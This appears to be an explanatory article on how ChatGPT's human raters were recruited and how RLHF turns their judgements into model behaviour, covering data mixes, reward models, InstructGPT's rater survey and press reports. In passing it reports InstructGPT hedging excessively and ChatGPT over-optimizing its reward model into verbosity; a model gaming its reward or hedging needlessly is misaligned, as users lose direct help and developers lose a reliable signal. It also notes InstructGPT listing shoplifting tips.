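# Who rated ChatGPT's answers, and how the choice of raters shapes what a model says

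## How ChatGPT learns from web text and from human raters

ChatGPT is a conversational program that the AI company OpenAI released in 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI trained the model in two broad phases, first on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and then on answers people had written and judgements people had made about the model's own answers. Anyone who does either job is a rater. OpenAI has also called these people labelers and AI trainers, and other companies and researchers call them annotators or prompt reviewers.

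Press reports have described ChatGPT's early raters as well educated. The claim that ChatGPT has the values and manners of highly educated OpenAI staff needs separate evidence on three points: whether the raters were employees, whether they were highly educated, and whether the model took on their values and manners. An employee is on the payroll of the company that builds the model, while a contractor is paid by the hour or the task, either directly or through a data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters for AI developers. A rater's education has no fixed relation to employment status. For example, a biologist with a doctorate may rate answers on an hourly contract.

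The remaining claim, that most of the feedback came from these people, is hard to check. Counting the raters is not enough, because some do far more work than others. The share also depends on the unit used, since a rater who puts nine answers in order has supplied one ranking, or 36 pairwise judgements. OpenAI (2022), in the post that introduced ChatGPT, called the raters "human AI trainers" and did not state their number, education or terms of employment.

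Even full answers to all three questions would not show how much the raters' background affects what ChatGPT writes. A turn of phrase or a political leaning could also come from the web text, from the rules OpenAI gave its raters, or from the method that turns thousands of separate judgements into one score. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how ChatGPT was trained.

### Pretraining and its sources

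In the first phase, pretraining, the network reads a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that followed more probable. Nobody labels the text by hand. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text in the style of the people who write it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a good reason for training the model further. If half of all people believe a misconception, the model should know about it, but developers do not want the model to assert it half of the time.

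The most detailed public account of an OpenAI pretraining mix is from 2020 and concerns GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT's model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list five sources:

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training examples | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
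| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the monthly crawls of 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes, choosing pages by their similarity to reference collections it considered high quality. Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from the internet. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that OpenAI has not released them.

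The developer's preferences shaped the training data well before any rater was involved. WebText2 holds about 4% of the tokens in the table but supplied 22% of the training examples, because Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they thought better. Training covered WebText2 almost three times but less than half of Common Crawl.

Social media played a part in the training data through WebText2, which held the web pages that Reddit posts linked to rather than the posts themselves. A page qualified if the post linking to it had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's points for approval by other users. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes an early version, with links up to October 2018, as 20.3 million documents. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a similar open dataset, explains that upvotes on Reddit serve as a stand-in for the quality of the linked page.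 Reddit's voters were not raters, because they judged web pages and never saw a model's answer, but the preferences of this large, self-selected group helped decide which writing GPT-3 was trained on three times. Brown and colleagues list no source made up of social media posts, though a general crawl of the web may well have picked some up.

OpenAI built the first ChatGPT on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, so GPT-3's data mix does not describe it. The available figures for GPT-3.5 are outside estimates. Every language model comes with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and the order in which it merges letters into longer pieces reflects the text it was built from. From this order, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that about 63% of the data behind GPT-3.5 was code, 27% web text and 7% books. It also estimates that 39% of the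 text behind GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model of 2024, was in languages other than English, against about 3% for GPT-3.5. There is some evidence that the method works, since it gives 99.1% English for GPT-2, whose data OpenAI had filtered to be English only. But a developer may build a tokenizer from one mix and train the model on another, so these figures are only rough indications.

OpenAI's later disclosures give little detail. In May 2024 the company announced an agreement with Reddit that would give it access to Reddit's Data API, a live and structured feed of posts, so that its tools could "better understand and showcase" Reddit content (OpenAI, 2024). Reddit would build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would become an advertising partner. According to the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns shares in Reddit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Reddit Partner on Data Licensing,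 AI-Powered Features, Advertising* reported that OpenAI would train models on Reddit content under the deal. That may be right, but the announcement doesn't mention training, and OpenAI could use the feed to look up recent posts when answering users' questions without training models on them.

According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, a Californian law then required developers to publish documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. OpenAI complied with a short page, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which lists publicly available data, data from partners, synthetic data (text that models generate) and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The page contains nothing else about the trainers. The data total trillions of tokens. Goodwin (2026), a law firm that compared the first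 filings, notes that neither OpenAI nor its competitor Anthropic identified specific datasets. OpenAI also dates the first use of its datasets to 2021, a year after it published GPT-3, so the summary may not cover GPT-3's training data at all.

These gaps make it hard to trace a trait of ChatGPT to its raters. Without knowing the pretraining mix, an outsider cannot rule out that the trait was already common in the web text. A more promising approach is to compare a base model with the same model after human feedback, since the two differ only in the later training.

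### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the methods it used for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and changed only some details of the data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those methods in full.

Raters first write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. For InstructGPT, raters answered prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI or that the raters had made up themselves. For ChatGPT, they wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The model is then trained on these demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, in which it predicts the next token, as in pretraining. Raters' wording enters the model most directly at this stage, because the model imitates the text they submit. OpenAI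 reported in its launch post that ChatGPT's raters could consult suggestions written by a model, so some of their phrasing may have come from a model. It also reported mixing the new conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, converted into dialogue form, so InstructGPT's raters helped train ChatGPT as well.

The next step is to collect comparisons. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one, which Rafailov and colleagues give as a reason for moving from demonstrations to preferences. For ChatGPT, OpenAI picked a model-written message at random from the trainers' conversations, had the model produce several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. In InstructGPT, each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

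From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs out of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the layer that outputs tokens with one that outputs a score. What links the scores to the raters' choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

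P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. It is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

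The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the reward model as a proxy that developers should test on comparisons it has not seen, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute value. The formula also assumes that everybody's choices reflect a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this assumption fails. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality stands out in each pair, and different raters may want different things.

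### Reinforcement learning and the pull of the starting point

In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization then changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model applies what it learned from the raters' comparisons to prompts they never saw, and no rater looks at these answers. OpenAI repeated the cycle of comparison and training several times for ChatGPT.

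Left alone, this process would chase the score into odd corners where the reward model is no longer reliable. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty, and the quantity that training maximises is

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. It is zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage for their main models, because the models had become worse at some standard language tests. Web text therefore shapes the model at the end of training as well as at the beginning.

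For this objective there is an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write out. The best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). For a choice between two answers, that comes to

new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

By the Bradley–Terry formula, e^(r_A − r_B) is the odds that the raters preferred A to B. The final odds are therefore the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Real training only approximates this, and the training data rarely includes many judgements of the same pair of answers. But the formula shows how the final odds depend on the starting odds, the raters' preferences and β.

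Take a question on which people differ. In group 1, 80% prefer answer A to answer B. In group 2, only 30% do. A rater pool (everyone whose judgements go into one training set) that is 90% group 1 will prefer A in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of comparisons. An even pool will prefer it in 55%. The pool's odds are 3 to 1 in the former case and about 1.22 to 1 in the latter. Suppose that the model starts out indifferent between the answers and that the penalty weight is 0.5. Then 1/β is 2, training squares the odds, and they become 9 to 1 and about 1.49 to 1. The model trained on the lopsided pool gives answer A 90% of the time, and the one trained on the even pool 60%. Other pools and a weaker penalty give these figures:

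| Rater pool | Pool prefers A | Reward gap, r_A − r_B | Model gives A, β = 0.5 | Model gives A, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All group 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 99.6% |
| 90% group 1 | 75% | 1.10 | 90% | 99% |
| Half and half | 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 69% |
| All group 2 | 30% | −0.85 | 16% | 3% |

With a penalty weight of 1, a model that started out equally likely to give either of two answers would match the raters' split between them. With a lower weight, it exaggerates the split, so a three-to-one majority among the raters can lead ChatGPT to give the majority's answer almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that when the reward strongly influences the model, small differences between scores, and small errors in them, greatly change how likely each answer is.

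The model's starting point matters just as much. If the model starts with a 10% chance of giving answer A, perhaps because A is rare on the web, the lopsided pool raises that chance to 50% and the even pool raises it to 14%, with the same raters and penalty as before. Someone who saw only that the model gives A half the time might conclude that its raters were evenly divided, when three quarters of their judgements favoured A.

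The observer also cannot work backwards from the comparisons to the raters. The reward model receives prompts and answers without the raters' names, incomes or degrees. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A 75% preference for A could come from the 90–10 pool above or from a uniform pool in which every rater mildly prefers A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone, however many a developer collects, cannot reveal which types of rater a mixed pool contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings but trained the reward model on the pairs.

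Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a hypothetical example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer users lose information on which their place at college may depend. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not how much the difference mattered.

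This training takes far less computation than pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), while the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A few dozen people can evidently change how a model behaves, at least by their own judgment, with under 2% of the computation used for pretraining.

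### Where the developer's choices enter

The example varied only the mix of raters. A real developer makes several other decisions, and each could change the 75% or the 55% even if the raters' backgrounds stayed the same.

Ouyang and colleagues first recruited contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor, then used a screening test to choose among them. The test partly measured how often a candidate agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The researchers' judgement therefore shaped the pool of raters, because contractors whose views differed much from theirs were less likely to be hired.

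Ratings also depend on the developer's written instructions about what counts as a good answer. For InstructGPT, employees wrote these instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same rater could correctly prefer different answers at the two stages. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', and that the exact effect of different instructions needs more study. For example, InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions, and they suspect that this came partly from an instruction to reward "epistemic humility". If they are right, it would be a mistake to attribute the hedging only to the raters' academic temperament.

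The choice of prompts is less visible. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the later group towards its own networks. Raters could express preferences only about answers to the prompts they were given, and they did not see what the customer wanted the answer for.

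Quality checks determine which judgements are kept. OpenAI told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, which is sensible but means that fewer people rate specialised questions. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so there was no second judgement to check for disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such data as ground truth, because people produce them under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry.

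Finally, the aggregation rule, which turns many judgements into one score, can change which answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward modelling, given enough data and a flexible enough network, ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other candidates. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, and the other 45 prefer B to C and C to A. Answer A beats each rival by 55 to 45, so its average is 55%. Answer B loses to A by 45 to 55 but beats C with every rater, so its average is 72.5%. The reward model will therefore score B highest, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If C, which no rater put first, were removed, A would score highest.

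Halpern and colleagues note that many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. A then wins in the example, even though the same 100 people hold the same opinions. Majority voting also discards the size of the majority, so if enough people judged each pair, the 75% pool and the 55% pool of the earlier example would produce identical labels. Borda-style scoring tends to favour answers that everyone finds acceptable over those that some love and others dislike, and Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that it rewards blandness. A chatbot's blandness may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from its raters.

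### AI graders and automatic checks

Human judgement is no longer the only source of feedback, and for some tasks developers can do without it. *From Approximation to Emergence* says preference labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems, or programs that verify a result. The choice of source limits which distinctions a reward model can learn.

An AI grader is a language model that compares answers in place of human raters. Rafailov and colleagues describe a setup in which people contribute only a text rubric, which a model applies to produce preference data, for instance about how harmful an answer is. This shifts human influence to the few people who write the rubric. In many companies they will be employees, so the practice may give staff more influence than they had when contractors compared each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written "constitution",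 a list of principles for such a grader, is a way of combining preferences, and that somebody must decide what happens when its principles conflict. The grader's judgments also reflect what it learned from its own raters.

When a mathematical problem has a known answer or code must pass a set of tests, a program can assign the reward, and no learned score is necessary. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the usual training algorithms work with any such reward. People still choose the problems and write the tests, but a rater's taste has little effect on whether a program runs. The raters' background should therefore matter least in mathematics and code, and most for tone, advice and contested opinions, where no program can check the answer. OpenAI does not disclose how it now divides the work. Its Californian summary lists synthetic data alongside material from trainers and users but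 gives no proportions, so outsiders cannot calculate from it what share of ChatGPT's present feedback comes from people.

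## InstructGPT: forty contractors and the one published survey of them

The best-documented raters behind ChatGPT are the people who worked on InstructGPT, whose dataset OpenAI reused for ChatGPT's launch. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who supplied the training data and carried out the main evaluations. They thank 39 raters by name in the paper's acknowledgements.

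The contractors worked closely with OpenAI's researchers, who trained newcomers and answered their questions during the work. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could communicate easily with a few contractors who did the task full-time. Contractors who spent whole working days under this guidance probably picked up much of the researchers' idea of a good answer, whatever they had studied.

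### How OpenAI chose the raters

OpenAI's earlier projects with human feedback had mostly concerned summaries. InstructGPT had to answer all kinds of prompts from customers, and some of these touched on sex, violence or politics. Ouyang and colleagues therefore looked for raters who could recognise harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

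| What the candidate did | What OpenAI measured | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' own flags | 75% |
| Ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | The average of the researchers' marks | 6 out of 7 |
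| Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | The candidate's own assessment | None |

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively spot offensive speech about many different groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire people by their demographic traits, so it used the self-assessment instead. The researchers chose candidates who did well on all four parts. They worked from anonymized data, but the final choice was subjective, and the cut-offs were only guides.

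The test didn't require a degree. Three of its four parts used the researchers' judgement as the standard, so a candidate who left education after high school but agreed with them about what was offensive could have outscored one with a doctorate who didn't. Education may still have helped, since universities train people to write careful prose about delicate subjects. Many of the candidates may also have been graduates already, because of who looks for this work on Upwork. OpenAI published nothing about the education of the candidates it rejected, so there is no way to tell whether the test favoured graduates.

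A 75% cut-off was fairly demanding. A candidate choosing at random between two answers would agree with the researchers half the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, give or take four points. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests OpenAI wanted contractors who agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves.

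### What 19 raters reported about themselves

OpenAI later sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. The answers on education and age convert exactly into numbers of people:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Highest level of education | Master's degree 36.8% (7 people), undergraduate degree 52.6% (10), high school 10.5% (2), doctorate 0% |
| Age | 18–24: 26.3% (5), 25–34: 47.4% (9), 35–44: 10.5% (2), 45–54: 10.5% (2), 55–64: 5.3% (1) |
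| Gender | Male 50.0%, female 44.4%, nonbinary or other 5.6% |
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |

Most of the respondents were university graduates under 35, and only three gave their nationality as American. The figures for gender and nationality fit 18 people better than 19, so one respondent apparently skipped those questions.

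Later accounts have sometimes misreported these results. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose about their training data and values, says the raters were based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). But the 53% is the share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the 17% is the share with American nationality. Ouyang and colleagues write that the raters mostly lived in those two regions, but the published table has no question about residence. Only the four Filipinos gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The table has no South Asian category for ethnicity, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

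Of the 19 survey respondents, 17 (89%) had a degree. If all 19 belonged to the team of 40, between 42.5% (17 of 40) and 95% (38 of 40) of the team were graduates, since the education of the other 21 is unknown. This range may not hold if some respondents came from the separate group of raters OpenAI hired for testing. No respondent had a doctorate, but team members who didn't reply could have had one.

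The 19 respondents chose to reply, and they may have differed from those who didn't. Had they been picked at random from a team with only 29 graduates out of 40, they would have included 17 or more graduates about 2.5% of the time. A random sample would therefore have made a graduate share below three quarters unlikely. I expect most of the team had degrees, but the survey alone does not establish even a majority. All 19 respondents were glad they had done the job, and 17 thought the pay was fair, while the other two were neutral. (OpenAI did not publish the hourly wage.) Perhaps everyone on the team felt this way, or perhaps contented raters were more willing to fill in a survey.

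### The same question in WebGPT

Even a complete survey would not show how much of the feedback came from graduates, because OpenAI gave no breakdown of InstructGPT's data by rater. It did give one for a related project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Ten contractors from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 from the data vendor Surge AI provided the rest. Five of these 56 people provided about half of all the data.

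Each comparison took about 10 minutes and each demonstration about 15. The dataset's 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations therefore took roughly 5,100 hours. If the five busiest contractors did half of the comparisons and half of the demonstrations, they spent about 500 hours apiece, or three months of full-time work, and their education would have mattered as much to the dataset as that of the other 51 people combined. If InstructGPT's work was divided as unevenly, the share of its feedback that came from graduates could be well above or below 89%, even if every rater had answered the survey.

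Nakano and colleagues describe their contractors as "generally highly educated, usually with an undergraduate degree or higher", which they attribute to the difficulty of the tasks. Raters had to read two answers with their references, judge how trustworthy the references were, and mark how well they supported each claim. The researchers give no percentages for education, so the two pools are hard to compare precisely. They chose contractors through a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked the work by hand. They also measured how often raters agreed with them. The final rate was 74%, compared with 73% agreement among the raters themselves.

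The make-up of OpenAI's rater pools varied by project. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, 21 raters answered an optional survey. They had a range of educational backgrounds and were more likely to be White and American, whereas InstructGPT's respondents came mostly from Asia and Latin America. Neither survey is therefore a safe guide to OpenAI's raters in general.

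### Who wrote the prompts and the answers

Contractors decided much of what the model practised at first, and customers decided most of it later. The training data for the three stages came from these sources:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 (89%) | 1,430 (11%) | Demonstrations |
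| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 (20%) | 26,584 (80%) | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 (100%) | Nothing |

OpenAI needed the raters' prompts because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 a plain instruction. It asked raters to invent tasks of any kind, write instructions with several worked examples, and write prompts for uses people had mentioned when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT model was available, customers began sending it suitable instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user.

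The raters composed less than the figure of 11,295 suggests, because OpenAI could build several training items from one instruction with several worked examples by changing which examples the model saw first. The demonstrations were also short. For prompts that raters had written, the average was 38 tokens, and half were 18 tokens or shorter. For customers' prompts, the average was 88. All the demonstrations together, including those OpenAI set aside for validation, come to about 620,000 tokens, or the length of a few novels. The model could learn little about the style of a long essay by imitating these raters, so if InstructGPT's raters led ChatGPT to favor long, polished answers, they more likely did so through their rankings.

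There were far more rankings than demonstrations. The training set had 33,207 rankings, each yielding 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties. If 40 people had split the work evenly, each would have done about 830 rankings for the training set alone.

Few of the prompts raised questions of value directly. In the reward model's training data, raters marked 7.7% of prompts as asking for opinionated content, 6.9% as sensitive and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. OpenAI changed these categories during the project, so not every prompt was marked for each one. The most common use, at 45.6%, was generating text such as stories, advertisements and emails. Most of the raters' work was judging ordinary writing tasks, where a preference for a certain tone or length could matter on every prompt. More than 96% of the dataset was in English,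 including the work of raters from countries where English is not the main language.

### The rules raters worked under

Raters prioritized helpfulness during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues write that they really cared about the latter two. Prioritizing those during training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which OpenAI left for later work.

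In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and InstructGPT offers a list of suggestions. OpenAI attributes such answers to the priority on helpfulness in the training data. The raters may well have disapproved of shoplifting, but their instructions were to reward answers that gave users what they asked for.

The instructions for the final evaluation are more detailed, and OpenAI published an excerpt. A helpful answer uses clear language, does not ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It should also suit an international audience, so "football" should not mean American football, and "the president" need not be the American one. Raters could rank a more helpful answer above a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject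 was not high-stakes, as medicine, law and lending are. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

OpenAI's staff thus asked for polite, clear, service-minded answers, and a rater of any education who followed the rules would have favoured them. These rules governed the evaluation, so we cannot tell from them exactly what raters rewarded during training. Over the course of the project, OpenAI also revised instructions that confused people, gave raters feedback, and changed the features it asked them to record. The final dataset therefore mixes judgements from different stages, and a trait of the model could come from a rule that OpenAI later dropped.

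### How far raters agreed, and whether others agreed with them

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues consider this quite high for such a complex task, and it is close to the 73% among researchers in the summary project. If, as a simplification, each rater independently picks the more popular answer in every pair with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce this level of agreement. Roughly one judgement in six would then go against the majority of raters. Most comparisons had only one rater, so OpenAI could not have spotted these judgements.

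OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors to test whether the model had merely learned the tastes of these particular people. The second group took no screening test and contributed no training data. Its members preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did, which is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on the 40 contractors or on how OpenAI had screened them.

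The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did, and the gap is larger than the margins of error. One possible reason is that OpenAI sought a team that knew about many cultural groups, and such a team may disagree more. Another is that the two groups judged different sets of answers, some of which were easier to tell apart. Either way, selecting people who agreed with the researchers did not produce an unusually uniform team.

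OpenAI also tested whether a reward model trained on some members of the training team could predict the choices of the others. It split the raters into five groups with similar amounts of data, trained a model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by raters they had not. Guessing would get 50%, so their advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller with unfamiliar raters. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the team, with a small part specific to individuals.

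These results do not show that people from other backgrounds would have agreed. The held-out raters came through the same two vendors, and OpenAI published no separate figures on their education or nationality. In the five-group test, everyone had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions. Raters may have shared a preference because of their schooling, because the rules told them to, or because almost anybody would, and these tests cannot separate the explanations because they varied none of these factors.

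The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, often for reasons that had little to do with values or taste. In one sample the researchers picked to illustrate the difference, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more writing assignments on other subjects, and InstructGPT writes the story. A professor and a school-leaver would presumably both choose InstructGPT's answer, but they might disagree over two competent answers to a question about religion or child-rearing. A high win rate against GPT-3 doesn't measure that kind of disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues call the test with held-out raters a preliminary experiment and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model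 should do.

### Whose preferences the model follows

Ouyang and colleagues claim to have aligned the model only with the stated preferences of the raters and the researchers themselves, not with human values in general. They also point out that the raters were following instructions from the people paying them. A contractor might choose differently when looking for help with their own letter.

Customers also influenced the model through their prompts. A company that builds a product on the model may want something its users don't. The researchers give the example of a customer that wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform. OpenAI's customers also did not represent everyone who used language models, let alone everyone the models affected.

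The researchers do not say how much each of these influences mattered, so the model's manner could have come mostly from the staff's instructions or mostly from the contractors' own taste. Their account does count against the simplest version of the claim about educated employees, because contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, while employees influenced them through hiring, instructions and feedback.

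Ouyang and colleagues say they do not think the raters, the researchers or the customers are the right source of preferences. They also doubt that wider participation would solve the problem, because no single model can satisfy everyone. They suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of particular groups, though somebody would still have to decide which groups to include. They also suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, developers might give more weight to raters who belong to it. OpenAI would have needed to link each judgement to the rater's group to do this, but it had collected its demographic data anonymously.

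## The people who trained ChatGPT for its 2022 launch

InstructGPT's contractors wrote and ranked single answers. Training ChatGPT also required whole conversations, and OpenAI has published much less about the people who produced them. There is no survey of their backgrounds, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from four press reports published between January and September 2023. The reports describe several groups, some of which did work quite different from rating a chatbot's answers.

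### What OpenAI disclosed

The launch post describes the trainers' tasks and little else. Trainers who played both sides of a conversation decided what the imaginary user wanted as well as how the assistant replied. Trainers also supplied the questions behind the new rankings, because OpenAI took the messages for ranking from trainers' conversations with the chatbot. For InstructGPT, customers had sent 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. ChatGPT's trainers therefore probably had more influence over which subjects came up, and a subject that never occurred to them would have been missing from the new rankings.

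OpenAI thanked nearly ninety people by name at the end of the post but didn't identify any of them as trainers. Jan Leike, a researcher on that list, said in a later interview that "a large group of people" had read prompts and answers and chosen the answers they preferred, but he gave no number. He added that OpenAI had merged all this data into one training run, and that much of the work resembled what the company had done for InstructGPT.

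OpenAI called ChatGPT "often excessively verbose" and gave two reasons. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and training had over-optimized the model, meaning that it raised the reward score past the point where a higher score meant a better answer. The first reason is direct evidence that raters' taste affected ChatGPT's style, but it doesn't link that taste to education. A rater with many answers to judge might treat length as a quick sign of effort, whatever their schooling.

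Companies have a commercial reason to disclose so little. Josh Dzieza, a journalist who worked a few shifts as an annotator and interviewed more than two dozen others, writes that only companies that can afford this data can compete, and that those that have it are keen to keep it secret. Longreads excerpts his investigation in *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023).

### Contractors in the press reports

The New York Times came closest to the popular picture of ChatGPT's raters when it reported in September 2023 that hundreds of well-educated workers had helped to teach the chatbot. Their work fits the description in the launch post better than that of any other group covered in the press. But "well-educated" could mean a couple of years at college or a doctorate, and we can't tell from a general description of the workforce how many of its members had degrees.

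NBC News reported in May 2023 on American contractors who earned about $15 an hour. According to Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour*, NBC found that OpenAI relied heavily on such people for data labelling, which means tagging text or images so that a machine can learn to identify them. TechSpot says NBC interviewed two OpenAI contractors, who credited a hidden workforce with making ChatGPT more accurate and appealing. At $15 an hour, a full-time year comes to $31,200 before tax. That is low pay for an American graduate, but the contractors could still have had degrees, particularly if they did the work part-time or between jobs. Two contractors are too few to represent a workforce, and NBC's report came out a little over five months after the launch, when contractors could have been working on later versions of the model.

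Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) gives the largest headcount. People familiar with the matter told the news site in January that OpenAI had brought on roughly 1,000 remote contractors over six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% were data labellers and the rest were programmers. The article doesn't give either group's pay.

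Semafor does not say that the 600 or so labellers ranked ChatGPT's answers. It describes data labelling in general terms, as the creation of large sets of images, audio clips and other information. Some of the labellers may have worked on chat and others on OpenAI's image or speech models.

A software developer in South America told Semafor that he had taken an unpaid five-hour test for one of the programming jobs. OpenAI had neither hired nor rejected him when he spoke to Semafor. He had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem, then write the solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe the fault and how to correct it instead of just fixing it. Answers like these are demonstrations, and a model trained on them would learn to explain code as well as write it. It is unclear how many were used to train the first ChatGPT, since the hiring period ran until about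 two months after the launch.

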